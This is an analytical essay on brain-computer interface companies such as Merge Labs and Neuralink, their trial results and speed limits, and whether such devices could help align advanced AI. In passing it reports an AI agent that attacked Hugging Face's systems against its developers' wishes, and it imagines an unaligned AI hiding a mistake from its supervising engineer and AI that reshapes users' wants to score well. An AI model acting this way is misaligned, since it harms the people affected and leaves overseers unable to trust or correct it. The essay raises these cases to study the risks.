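BCI.INTEL lists Merge Labs' interface as being in preclinical research, with no published human data. The ultrasound hardware is closer to a product than the biology is. Butterfly Network, a US company, makes ultrasound transducers on silicon chips, which are smaller and easier to mass-produce than traditional ones. In 2023 it announced a five-year agreement with Forest Neurotech to develop what it called "the first implanted, whole-brain neural interface". The deal included $20 million in milestone payments to Butterfly, which also expected income from every unit sold.

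That agreement is with Forest, not Merge Labs. Norman and Aflalo know the chips well from their time at Forest, but Merge Labs would presumably need its own terms to use them in a product. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that another start-up, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound and without surgery, and will also license Butterfly's chips. If competitors can obtain similar chips, Merge Labs' advantage will have to come mainly from its reporter proteins.

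## Neuralink and other brain-interface companies with AI leaders behind them

Newspapers introduced Merge Labs in August 2025 as a rival to Elon Musk's Neuralink, and that description has persisted. But at the end of 2026, Neuralink had put implants in more than 30 people, while Merge Labs had a research programme but no patients or published human data.

### Neuralink's patients

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, the year after he and Altman co-founded OpenAI. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, was paralysed from the neck down after an accident at a lake. For eight years he had used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. In January 2024 a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circle of bone from his skull, and Neuralink's robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. A coin-sized device sends the signals wirelessly to a computer, and Arbaugh moves the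 cursor by thinking about where it should go. Vance writes that Arbaugh went ahead even though the first implant was bound to be the worst Neuralink would ever make.

Later that year Musk said only 10 to 15% of Arbaugh's implant was working. The second patient's implant did better, but Popular Science still put "successful" in quotation marks in its headline, *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Musk said even Arbaugh's implant had reached twice the world record for cursor control, though Popular Science could not tell which record he meant. In a 2017 Stanford study, three people with earlier implants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second.

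The number of Neuralink patients has grown much more slowly than Musk expected. *Neuralink in 2026*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor, reports that in mid-2024 he thought more than 1,000 people could have implants in 2026, and it counted 12 by late 2025. Neuralink announced in January 2026 that 21 people had enrolled in its trials, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). A third of them may have come from one London hospital, since UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* describes seven operations there between October and December 2025. By late November 2026 Neuralink's count was "30+", or about ten more people in ten months, which is a reasonable pace for trials still testing whether the operation is safe.

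On 25 November Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a trial called LINK. The company describes it as the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company uses to seek permission to sell a product. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has approved the trial, not the implant. Neuralink said that people with ALS may be eligible, but did not say how many participants it will recruit or how long the trial will last.

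### Speech, and how to judge it

In a Neuralink result from October 2026, a participant with ALS who can no longer speak normally produced 75 words per minute in the first week of using the implant. The software chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and 5.8% of the words it produced were wrong. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, Neuralink plans to recruit about six people for this trial who have lost the ability to communicate because of ALS, a stroke or a spinal cord injury. The trial mainly measures whether the device or the surgery harms participants within 12 months, with speech as a secondary measure.

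The best comparison for this result is T15, the man with ALS whose implant came from a team at the University of California, Davis. When Card and colleagues asked him to repeat sentences shown on a screen, their newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. Decoding was harder during his 19 months of independent use at home, so that figure does not apply there. His sentences at home averaged about 11 words. If 99% of the words had been right and the mistakes had fallen at random, about nine sentences in ten would have been perfect, but by his own strict rating only about half were. One decoded sentence that he marked "mostly correct" read "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

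In tests where he tried to make sounds, the decoder got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which took less effort, he reached about 50 words per minute with 96.5% accuracy. He came to prefer the silent method at home.

Before the implant, T15 managed six or seven words per minute, by speaking to a listener trained to understand him or by typing with a head-controlled mouse. With the implant, he averages 56 words per minute at home. Once his carers could start the system without a researcher, he used it on 364 of the next 397 days. Nearly all the electrodes were still picking up signals from neurons after 19 months, so electrodes inside the brain do not inevitably develop the trouble that Arbaugh's threads had.

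Neuralink's participant was therefore faster than T15 usually is, and somewhat less accurate than T15 in his silent tests. But the two results may not be comparable. In *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* ("Musk, who got ALS patients to speak, is not yet in first place"), 江流川 (2026) points out that Neuralink has not said whether 75 words per minute was an average or a peak, or whether it chose the sentences in advance. If it did choose them, T15's experience suggests that accuracy will fall when the participant talks freely. A good result over one week also doesn't show how well the device will work in its second year.

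In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had already reached 78 words per minute with a paralysed woman, whose implant also drove a talking face on a screen. A Stanford team reached 62 the same year, but with 23.8% of the words wrong. Neuralink came close to the San Francisco team's speed with far fewer mistakes than Stanford's team, and with a device that a company could plausibly manufacture. T15's wired system takes about 20 minutes to set up each day and is too bulky to take out of the house. Neuralink designs the threads, robot, wireless link and decoder itself, which 江流川 considers its main advantage.

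Neuralink also has a direct rival in Paradromics, a Texas start-up that is trying to help the same kind of patient by much the same method. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that the first person with its fully implanted device, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had talked to her grandchildren on the phone, choosing her own words.

### Is Merge Labs a rival to Neuralink?

At the end of 2026 the two companies compared as follows:

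| | Neuralink | Merge Labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Electrodes that record neurons' voltage | Ultrasound that detects blood flow and, later, engineered proteins |
| Surgery | A robot sews threads into the brain through a hole in the skull | Possibly a device on the dura, probably with gene therapy |
| Part of the brain | Small areas, so far mainly motor cortex | Large areas, if the plan works |
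| Delay in the signal | Milliseconds | One to two seconds for blood; perhaps a fraction of a second with the proteins |
| People with the device | More than 30 | None reported |
| Regulatory stage | Cleared for a pivotal trial | Preclinical |
| Money | $650 million raised in 2025, at a valuation of $9 billion | $252 million raised by January 2026, at a reported $850 million or so |
| First users | People with paralysis or speech loss | Patients, then as many people as possible |
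| Long-term aim | For Musk, "tight symbiosis" with AI | "Maximize human ability, agency, and experience" |

Whether Merge Labs and Neuralink compete for patients depends largely on Merge Labs' proteins. Without them, its signal would be slow, and its most promising uses would be treating conditions such as depression or tinnitus, which Neuralink's trials of cursor control and speech do not address. With fast proteins, Merge Labs could try to help people who cannot move or speak. It would then have to persuade them to accept a permanent genetic change to some of their neurons, and by then electrode implants might have been on sale for years.

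Merge Labs' answer would be to cover more of the brain. Aleph, another ultrasound start-up, estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. It considers that enough for controlling a cursor but far too little for capturing thoughts, because those are spread across the whole brain. Aleph has a product to sell, but few neuroscientists would dispute that electrodes sample very little of the brain.

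It is less clear how much wider coverage matters for giving instructions to a computer. T15 has only 256 electrodes, which were enough for him to hold conversations and keep his job. The motor cortex controls the muscles, so activity in a small patch of it reveals much of what a person has decided to say or do. Wider coverage would matter more for reading things that never become muscle commands, such as a mood, a mental picture or an idea that someone can't yet put into words. Neuralink has started with deliberate actions, while Merge Labs is betting that there is valuable information elsewhere in the brain and that ultrasound can read it.

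Both companies hope to sell to healthy people eventually, and could become serious rivals for those customers. They may already compete for engineers and investors. Merge Labs' closer technical competitors are other ultrasound companies. Aleph and Bridge Neurotech both hope to avoid surgery, and the Chinese start-up Gestala is also working on ultrasound. If one of them gets a useful signal through the skull, customers will have less reason to accept a Merge Labs device implanted beneath it.

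### Musk's reason for Neuralink

Musk's ambitions for Neuralink have always gone beyond medicine. In a 2017 interview with the blog Wait But Why, which Bashkansky quotes, he said that if the link between brain and AI were close enough, "the AI wouldn’t be “other”—it would be you". He also repeated the comparison with the cortex and the limbic system that he had made to Altman the year before.

Musk's argument depends on fast communication, because a person who communicates slowly would have little part in anything a fast AI did. In 2024 he predicted that Neuralink would eventually be "vastly exceeding the world record by orders of magnitude", and mentioned a figure of 100, apparently in bits per second.

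Neuralink is still a long way from that. At roughly one bit per character, 75 words per minute is 7 or 8 bits per second. Tesla North puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10, and Zheng and Meister's survey found about 10 for human behaviour in general. An implant that matched a healthy person's hands or voice would greatly help someone with ALS, but that person would be no better able to keep up with an AI than anyone else. To reach 100 bits per second, Neuralink would have to enable people to express themselves about ten times faster than anyone is known to have done by any means.

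Implants do not always outperform existing aids. With small targets on a screen, T15's implant was more than three times as fast as a camera that followed his gaze (2.9 bits per second against 0.8). With large targets, the camera was faster (2.6 against 1.7), and it needed no surgery. A healthy customer would similarly compare an implant with a keyboard, a microphone or a pair of glasses.

OpenAI and Merge Labs promise less than Musk does. OpenAI's announcement presented brain interfaces as a natural way to use AI, and Blania spoke of making the technology meaningful to people. They can achieve this with any customer who enjoys the product. Musk wants to protect people from AI, which would require giving a large part of humanity a fast link before AI gets too far ahead. Altman's 2017 essay was closer to Musk's position than anything Merge Labs published at its launch in 2026.

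Altman and Musk once gave similar reasons for wanting humans to merge with AI. They fell out over OpenAI, and their 2026 court case had nothing to do with brain interfaces. The feud probably explains why journalists called Merge Labs a "rival" when it had no product. It could eventually affect users, because each man also has a chatbot to promote. Neuralink's implant works like a mouse, so Arbaugh can open ChatGPT as easily as Musk's Grok. A device that relies on AI to guess what its user means might be much harder to separate from the company that supplies the AI, which in Merge Labs' case would probably be OpenAI.

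### How far other AI figures have followed

Musk and Altman founded brain-interface companies while leading or helping to lead AI companies, and OpenAI invested in Merge Labs. Two other cases from 2026 attracted similar headlines but involve much less commitment from the AI industry.

In September the futurist Ray Kurzweil, also a researcher at Google, became a "product and vision advisor" to Subsense. The four-year-old company has raised $27 million, about a tenth of Merge Labs' first round. It wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles, as they would an allergy spray. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles in the brain to read or stimulate neurons. The method involves no surgery but puts foreign material into the brain, so it doesn't fit the usual division between invasive and non-invasive devices.

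Subsense has so far experimented on mice, and the cap it displayed at its announcement was a non-working mock-up, Oreskovic reports. Kurzweil will advise on its plans and on how AI and neural interfaces might be combined. He told the audience that the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, because external devices slow people's access to AI. OpenAI makes a similar case for a more direct interface. Kurzweil's involvement may help Subsense attract attention and investors, but it is weak evidence that the nanoparticles will work, and Google did not join him.

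Naomi Bashkansky's move from OpenAI to Conduit in July is a stronger sign of personal conviction, since she gave up a job at a leading AI company for it, though she was a researcher there and not one of its leaders. Conduit's strategy for turning brain recordings into text is to collect far more data than any university has and train a large model on it, similar to how chatbots were developed. Bashkansky gives this need for data as a reason to avoid surgery, because too few people want a chip in their brain to provide enough. Neuralink has much cleaner signals, but from only about 30 people.

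Bashkansky reports that Conduit's predictions are getting closer in meaning to what its volunteers wrote, and that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data, so each tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement. If going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 produced a certain gain, the next gain of that size would take another 90,000 hours. She finds this encouraging and compares Conduit's progress to the era of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Language models kept improving in roughly this way for years, but they could draw on text that people had already written, whereas Conduit has to record every hour itself. She does not describe the hardware. In her sketch of 2030, Conduit also starts work on implants, for customers who want a more precise reading than a headband can give.

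These cases are not fully independent, since Musk, Altman and Bashkansky have all been part of OpenAI. One of Conduit's co-founders also says that Musk's 2017 interview inspired her to go into neurotechnology. Kurzweil is an exception, because he was forecasting a merger long before OpenAI existed. The other cases are better evidence of an idea that has circulated in and around OpenAI for a decade than of an industry-wide move into brain interfaces.

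## Whether a brain interface would make advanced AI safer

Supporters of brain interfaces often appeal to the dangers of AI, though a person can want one without expecting it to make AI safer. Some argue that a faster link would let people keep pace with AI. Others expect AI to serve people better if it can read their intentions directly, or warn that it will leave behind anyone without an interface. These arguments don't depend on Altman's 2017 claim that humans and AI would fight for dominance, so they could succeed even if that claim is wrong.

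### Keeping pace

The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a set of slides, gives an unusually complete version of the first argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. Market forces will push AI to superintelligence, and nobody has brakes that could stop it.
2. Caging a superintelligence will fail, and so will adding safeguards after building it.
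3. People therefore need "a competitive substrate", meaning hardware that can match the AI's.
4. A computer joined to the brain could give a person at least a hundred times as much storage and processing power.
5. Slow communication between the brain and the computer is what holds this back, so people need faster interfaces.

Musk's case for Neuralink is a shorter version of this argument, that AI makes people obsolete unless they merge with it. *AI as IA* (2025), a study of using AI to enhance human intellect, calls this the standard reasoning. Only the fifth step of the full argument requires a brain interface, and that step can be checked with arithmetic.

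### Ten bits per second

The estimate that people process about 10 bits per second comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey published in the journal Neuron. Its simplest example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. An English word has about five characters, and each carries only about one bit because a reader can usually guess the next letter from what came before. So the typist's rate is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

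Most people type much more slowly. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

The same conversion works for a language model. A token is a word or part of a word and averages about four characters. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would therefore produce about 400 characters, or about 400 bits, every second.

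| Activity | Bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| Typing at average speed | 4 |
| Typing at expert speed | 10 |
| Speaking to an audience, 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| One language model writing 100 tokens a second | 400 |
| A thousand such models working at once | 400,000 |

These figures measure the amount of text, not its quality, and they are rough. Zheng and Meister list a second figure for speech, 39 bits per second, from a 17-language study that took less account of how predictable language is.

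The senses carry information far faster than any of these activities. The colour-sensing cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and Zheng and Meister put the senses as a whole at about a billion. People therefore act on roughly one bit in every hundred million. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person does, and nobody knows why the brain needs billions of neurons to reach that rate.

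An interface that replaced the keyboard might raise an average typist's output from 4 bits per second to 10 or a little more, which dictation already does. To match even one language model in the example, the typist would have to become a hundred times faster, and if the model's speed doubled, so would the gap.

### Which bottleneck an interface removes

A device that reads brain activity helps people give an AI instructions, but they also have to understand what the AI does in response. Giving the original instruction by thought might have saved the person in the example half a minute. The model would write about 1.4 million characters in an hour, which would take that person nine to fourteen hours to read at 28 to 45 characters a second.

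Managers don't read everything their staff write, and they can start a lot of work with a few words. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person telling a robotic exoskeleton "Siri: sip beer" and leaving the rest to the machine. This works only if the machine can be trusted, and someone who cannot check an AI's work has to rely on its being aligned, however quickly they can give it orders.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a device that writes to the brain could speed up understanding. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to the book, lists his main objections to brain interfaces as a route to superintelligence: the devices carry serious health risks, they have to compete with eyes and ears that already work very well, and the brain is probably limited in other ways.

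Bostrom's last objection, the most important one here, is that sending more information to the brain would do little to speed up thought. The eye already delivers millions of bits per second to a large area of the brain that specialises in interpreting them. Engineers would also have to upgrade the parts that make sense of the information, which are most of the brain. That would take a prosthesis for the whole brain, which would be an artificial general intelligence, and anyone who could build one would have no reason to implant it.

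Information that arrived in the brain already sorted might be easier to absorb than a page of text, so Bostrom may have been too pessimistic about modest gains. But McConaghy's scenario ends close to where Bostrom said the idea would lead. In McConaghy's slides, the computer's share of the combined mind grows until it exceeds the brain's, and eventually the biological part disappears. He insists that "it's all still you", but if nearly all the thinking happens in the computer, what this mind does will depend on the computer's goals, and a fast connection to a brain does not determine those goals.

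### Replies to the estimate

Fingers and mouths may be slower than the mind, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate the speed of thought from the speed of movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and this step requires almost no movement. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that fingers and the voice "are not a tight bottleneck".

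They also use the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with twenty yes-or-no questions. If the guesser usually wins, the first player chose from at most about a million things (2^20). That is at most 20 bits in the few seconds it took to choose, or again 10 bits per second or less. This is weaker evidence, because it counts only the final choice and not other things the player may have considered and rejected.

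So a faster inner stream remains possible. Jiang doubts it because brains evolved to control bodies, and the timing of brain rhythms gives this view some support. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, but their rhythms kept almost the same timing, perhaps because muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals.

Even Britton Sauerbrei, one of the neuroscientists who objected that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of the body, told The New York Times that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American, in *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, that neural engineering might never get past the limit.

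The best reply for interface companies comes from Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Angle runs Paradromics, Neuralink's direct rival, so he has a stake in the answer. He accepts that people make decisions at between 10 and 50 bits per second, but argues that they don't experience life at that rate. He imagines a carnival game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but would miss everything that makes the game fun.

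Angle is right about what patients may want, and his argument gives companies a good reason to build interfaces with far more capacity than 10 bits per second. But it offers little reassurance about superintelligence, because keeping pace with AI would require faster decisions and understanding, and Angle grants that both are slow.

Current devices for healthy people are slower still. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people achieved about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with a headband. Even hopeful forecasts imply modest speeds. The longest of the three instructions that Bashkansky imagines her headband extracting in 2027 has about 120 characters and takes ten seconds of thought, which is 12 bits per second, roughly the speed of an expert typist. Her device would save a lot of effort, but it would not let her keep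 up with the agents she was directing.

### Reading intent

The second argument starts from the observation that people often struggle to tell an AI what they want. OpenAI expects Merge Labs' interfaces to use AI that can "interpret intent". Bashkansky predicts that by 2030, using an AI without her headband will feel like talking to "a superpowered alien" that is eager to help but unsure what she wants.

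Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, went further in early 2024. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, published in Hyperdimensional, he suggested that an AI with enough access to people's brain activity could put their wishes into words better than they could. His example is an essay that someone has in mind but hasn't written. The AI would detect connections between the essay's themes that the person only half notices, turn them into a prompt and have the essay ready in seconds.

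As an argument about safety, this needs four premises:

1. AI often fails people because it does not know what they want.
2. Brain activity contains information about their wishes that they leave out of their words.
3. An interface can extract that information accurately.
4. An AI that knows what people want will act on it.

The first is true of many everyday mistakes. The second is also plausible, since people know much that they have never put into words. Ball hopes AI could learn some of it this way.

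The third is harder. Bashkansky compares decoded thoughts to a weak GPS signal in a city, which becomes useful once software combines it with a map and a planned route. But this method depends on the driver being on a road, and a language model similarly relies on what people usually think. It will do best with ordinary requests, and may turn an unusual wish into a similar, more common one.

The fourth premise assumes that the AI is already aligned. Any capable language model can predict, without a brain scan, that a company does not want its test agent to break into another company's computers. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could have predicted that its developers would object, but it lacked sufficient motivation to act on their wishes.

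The sceptical post *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* says that using a BCI to align an AI that is already aligned is "of course, trivial". It also rejects Musk's comparison between AI and the brain's limbic system, because the limbic system is not an optimiser that is more intelligent than the cortex and has different goals. Evolution never had to keep a much more intelligent part of the brain aligned with the rest.

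Better knowledge of the user could make an unaligned AI more dangerous. One reply in a forum discussion, *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, treats access to a person's neural state as something an unaligned AI should not have. For example, an AI that is hiding a mistake from the engineer who supervises it currently has to guess from her questions whether she suspects anything. With access to her brain activity, it might notice her doubt before she had decided to ask.

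### Passing wishes and considered wishes

Even a loyal AI would have to decide which of a person's wishes to serve. For example, a good interface would detect someone's real wish to send an angry reply at 9:00, but by 9:05 that person may be glad they didn't send it.

According to Jiang, a sensitive device would pick up many states like this. The brain prepares actions and then cancels them, and it activates words that a person is reading, imagining or trying not to say. A classifier might identify an emotion or a preference before the person is willing to express it. Speech and typing filter most of this out, because saying something takes a small act of commitment.

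*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes how an AI agent could read a person's brain signals, infer what the person wants and take helpful actions with very little effort from them. Saving effort is the appeal, but making that effort also helps people distinguish a considered wish from a passing one.

The obvious remedy is to show people each instruction and ask them to confirm it, but this protects them less the more an AI does with a single thought. A short instruction would be quick to confirm, since reading Bashkansky's 120 characters takes three or four seconds and saying yes takes one bit. Reading Ball's finished essay would take longer, perhaps two or three minutes for a thousand words, and judging whether it expressed what the person really thought might take an afternoon.

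Confirmation also assumes that people can recognise their own considered wishes. If an AI could state someone's desires better than they could, they might approve any fluent version it offered, and they would have no independent way to tell whether the wish was their own or came from the AI.

### Feeds with access to the brain

Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which exploits short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. A feed relies on what people do, such as what they tap and how long they look at it. Someone who feels tempted by a video but scrolls past it signals to the company that they weren't interested.

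A device that reads the brain could also record the temptation. Jiang compares a high-capacity BCI to a side-channel probe, a tool used to extract a computer's secrets indirectly, for instance from its power use. The device would detect attention, arousal, fatigue and errors to some degree. A company that wanted to keep people watching could learn which images tempted them, at what time of day their resistance was lowest, and how close they had come to giving in.

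None of this would be inevitable. The same data might show that a user felt worse after an hour of scrolling, and a company that charged a subscription could use it to help them stop. The effect would depend on the system's goal, as it does with today's feeds, but a brain interface would make the system much better at pursuing whichever goal it had.

A device that writes to the brain could change what a user wants directly, whereas a feed has to find something the user already wants or influence their wants slowly through what it shows. If a company judged its AI by user satisfaction, the AI could score well either by giving users what they wanted or by changing their wants to match what it provided. Asking users for confirmation would not protect them, because the device would be acting on the same brain that gives the confirmation.

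Such a device could change what a person craves without writing sentences or beliefs. One hoped-for use of ultrasound is treating addiction by weakening cravings. If engineers learn to do that reliably, they will probably also learn to strengthen cravings. In her sketch of 2030, Bashkansky wants technology that writes to the brain to make hers as adaptable as it was when she was 18. That might help her learn, but it would presumably also make her brain easier for others to shape.

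*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* proposes treating the AI in a neural interface as a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first. That would be a sensible rule for companies, and it addresses Altman's example well, because feeds do roughly what their owners want. It would not help much with an AI whose owners had lost control of it, because a court can punish a company for breaching the duty but can't make its software act in the user's interests.

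### Privacy and security

Ball, who generally opposes early regulation, makes an exception for data about what goes on in people's minds. He asks what a subpoena or a search warrant would mean once companies stored such data. A government could also demand it from every user at once. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* cites an earlier analysis of whether BCIs could help a totalitarian regime last indefinitely.

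Hackers, who can already show people false messages by taking over their phones, might also change how people feel about those messages by taking over an interface that can send signals into the brain. If millions of people used the same device, one software flaw could expose them all. Connecting many brains to the internet would therefore give a hostile AI a new means of influence.

### Being left behind

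People who warn that AI will leave humanity behind fear different things. Blania worries that AI might mean little to people without a brain interface, which is why he told Core Memory that such a device was "equally important as AGI itself".

The claim that a brain interface would make advanced AI safer is hard to defend. A device that widens people's experience will not protect them from artificial general intelligence that is hostile or indifferent to them, and if the technology turns out well, people without the device may still lead good lives.

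Ball is more worried about losing control. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant first, then the equivalent of a company with ten employees, then a hundred, then a thousand. These systems would deal with one another in ways people could not follow in detail. To stop this growth, governments would have to police software or data centres worldwide, with extensive surveillance and force, and he doubts that they will. He finds it hard to imagine how people will keep "our collective grasp on the world" without further breakthroughs, and he expects one of them to be a faster fusion of humans and machines.

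Ball's description of the problem is persuasive, and it does not require an AI that wants to harm anyone. He admits that "we have no idea" whether such technologies would let people keep pace. In his example, the world becomes hard to understand because too much is happening, so people would need to take in and judge more of it. A faster way to give orders would not help with that, just as it would not help with the fourteen hours of reading. It might even make things worse, since each person could set more agents to work.

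Ball compares AI to writing, which let people examine their own thoughts and so made longer chains of reasoning possible. The comparison is a good one, but it gives little support to brain interfaces. Writing changed how people think by giving them something stable to look at, and they take it in through their eyes at ordinary speed. Ball acknowledges that a breakthrough in user interface design may be all people need. Better summaries, diagrams and tools for checking what AI agents have done could help people keep understanding the world, and people could try them without waiting for a medical trial.

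Others fear being left behind by their colleagues. At the 2026 TED conference, D. Scott Phoenix predicted that his audience would eventually choose brain implants, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). "Someone you work with will get it first," he said, adding that the advantages would in the end be hard to compete with.

He may be right about the pressure. But if one lawyer gets an implant to outperform another, who then gets one to catch up, both have taken a medical risk and neither has gained anything against AI. Armies could end up in the same position. *AI as IA* relays reports that the US and Chinese armed forces are considering BCIs to speed up communication and decisions among soldiers and commanders. Faster decisions might help one side win a battle, but if both sides decide faster, they have less time to notice a mistake.

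Olson (2026), a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, supports neurotechnology for patients but thinks healthy adults who used it to gain a competitive advantage would be making a harmful trade-off. Ball would leave the choice to each individual, but he worries most that people may be unable to opt out. He doubts that markets alone would protect those who wanted to.

### If superintelligence comes first

All three arguments also require the interface to work before superintelligence exists, because after that it would be too late to help people align it. The interface would probably have to be in wide use by then, since a few thousand users would not be enough for humanity to keep pace with AI.

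Neuralink is a useful guide to how long this takes. It started in 2016, put its first implant in a person in January 2024 and got permission for a pivotal trial in November 2026. At the same pace, Merge Labs would treat its first patient around 2034 and begin a pivotal trial around 2036. Merge Labs could be faster because its founders have already imaged people's brains with ultrasound, or slower because it also has to deliver new genes to neurons. Blania said only that the work "will probably take many years". But Altman wrote in June 2025 that the takeoff towards superintelligence had already begun.

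Healthy customers would come later still. In 2014, Bostrom doubted that healthy people would volunteer for brain surgery without a very large benefit. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep-brain implants did worse than comparable patients on verbal fluency, attention and memory. An interface that stayed outside brain tissue might avoid some of those effects, but Merge Labs' early customers would probably have to accept gene therapy instead.

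Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, summarizes the position fairly in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023): making people smarter could help with alignment "if it were at scale before AGI", but he did not expect the available methods to achieve much by then.

Supporters can reply that only a few people would need to be enhanced. Alignment is a research problem, and a few dozen researchers with much better memory or reasoning might solve it for everybody. This is probably the strongest argument connecting brain interfaces with alignment, but it requires the most advanced kind of device. T15's implant lets him speak and work again, though it doesn't make him better at mathematics, and no existing interface is known to improve a healthy person's reasoning by nearly enough.

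A second reply is that AI will shorten the wait. OpenAI expects it to accelerate Merge Labs' research, and AI can design proteins and analyse recordings faster than people. It can't shorten a five-year safety study to one year, although better simulations might reduce the number of studies that fail.

This reply is also limited because an AI that could compress decades of neuroscience into a year or two would itself be close to superintelligence. People would have to trust it before they had the device meant to make it safe. The plan works only if AI becomes able to do the research before it becomes dangerous, with enough time in between for the device to reach people.

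Society could try to lengthen that period. Bashkansky writes that how superhuman people become by 2035 depends on how superhuman they decide to make their AIs, and she raises the possibility of a slower pace. That would give researchers time to work on alignment directly as well as on brain interfaces, so someone concerned mainly about safety would want the delay whether or not they believed in the merge. McConaghy rules out a delay at the start of his argument, when he says there are no brakes.

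The remaining possibility is that the device matters after superintelligence arrives. If AI is already safe, an interface might help people follow what it is doing, take part in decisions and enjoy the results. The interface would not have to arrive before superintelligence, which fits "The Gentle Singularity", where alignment comes first and plugging in is optional. In this version, a brain interface would not be what solves alignment, but it might still help keep people from gradually handing over every decision because they could no longer follow the reasons.

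### Brain research as an aid to alignment

Brain recordings might help with alignment much sooner, without any customer wearing a device. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by researchers at several universities and institutes, starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore the world safely and can cooperate. It examines several ways to draw on the brain to make AI safer, including fine-tuning AI systems on recordings of brain activity, copying aspects of the brain's architecture, and using neuroscience methods to work out what is happening inside an AI.

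Brain interfaces might improve the feedback that AI companies get from people. Developers commonly train language models on human judgements of which answer is better. A person may prefer an answer because it is correct, or because it is flattering and they are tired. If developers could use brain recordings to tell these cases apart, they would have a better training target. A few hundred paid volunteers in a laboratory might be enough. Errors in reading their brains would spoil some data but would not send anyone's passing thoughts to an agent.

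An AI could still learn to predict human judgements very accurately without adopting them as its own goals. Humans are also an imperfect model, because people with the same kind of brain lie and start wars as well as cooperate. But this research could make a real contribution to alignment, and Merge Labs could help with it. An ultrasound system that recorded from large parts of an animal's brain would be valuable to neuroscientists even if no healthy person ever bought one. Neither Merge Labs nor OpenAI gave this as a reason for the company at its launch.

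The same research could also make AI more powerful. In *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?*, Bain, McCay and Singh (2026) suggest that advanced neurotechnology will produce more data and better models of the brain, which AI researchers could use. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large AI models directly on human brain data, partly to overcome the limitations of current systems. Its section "Toward Artificial Superintelligence" discusses new architectures based on findings from the brain recordings.

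## What Altman said in 2026 and how critics read the venture

Throughout 2026, Altman argued publicly that AI should strengthen people and leave them in charge. His most widely reported statements that year did not mention Merge Labs, which launched in January. Critics who wrote about his idea of a merge therefore relied mainly on what he had said years earlier.

### Altman on people and AI, April to August

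At a company event on 6 April, Altman described how his thinking about safety had changed. In OpenAI's transcript, *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), he says that "classical" AI safety thinking assumed that there would be very few AIs and that only their behaviour mattered. He now expected many AIs, including open-source models that no company could control, and wanted society to build defences such as more secure software and early detection of new pathogens.

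This change weakens his 2017 argument, in which humanity faced a single rival species and could avoid conflict by joining it. If there are many AIs from different makers, some used for attack and some for defence, it is hard to say which of them people should merge with.

When the moderator asked what good things were coming, Altman mentioned cures for diseases, new materials, cheap energy, and software or video games made to order. "The Gentle Singularity" had included brain-computer interfaces among such advances the year before, but Altman did not mention them this time, three months after Merge Labs launched.

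Later that month OpenAI published Altman's *Our principles*, in which he wrote that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time". In 2017 he had used "co-evolution" to mean that people and their software had already begun to merge, but here he meant that society needs time to adapt to each new level of AI. He told the podcaster David Senra much the same in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), and added that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future".

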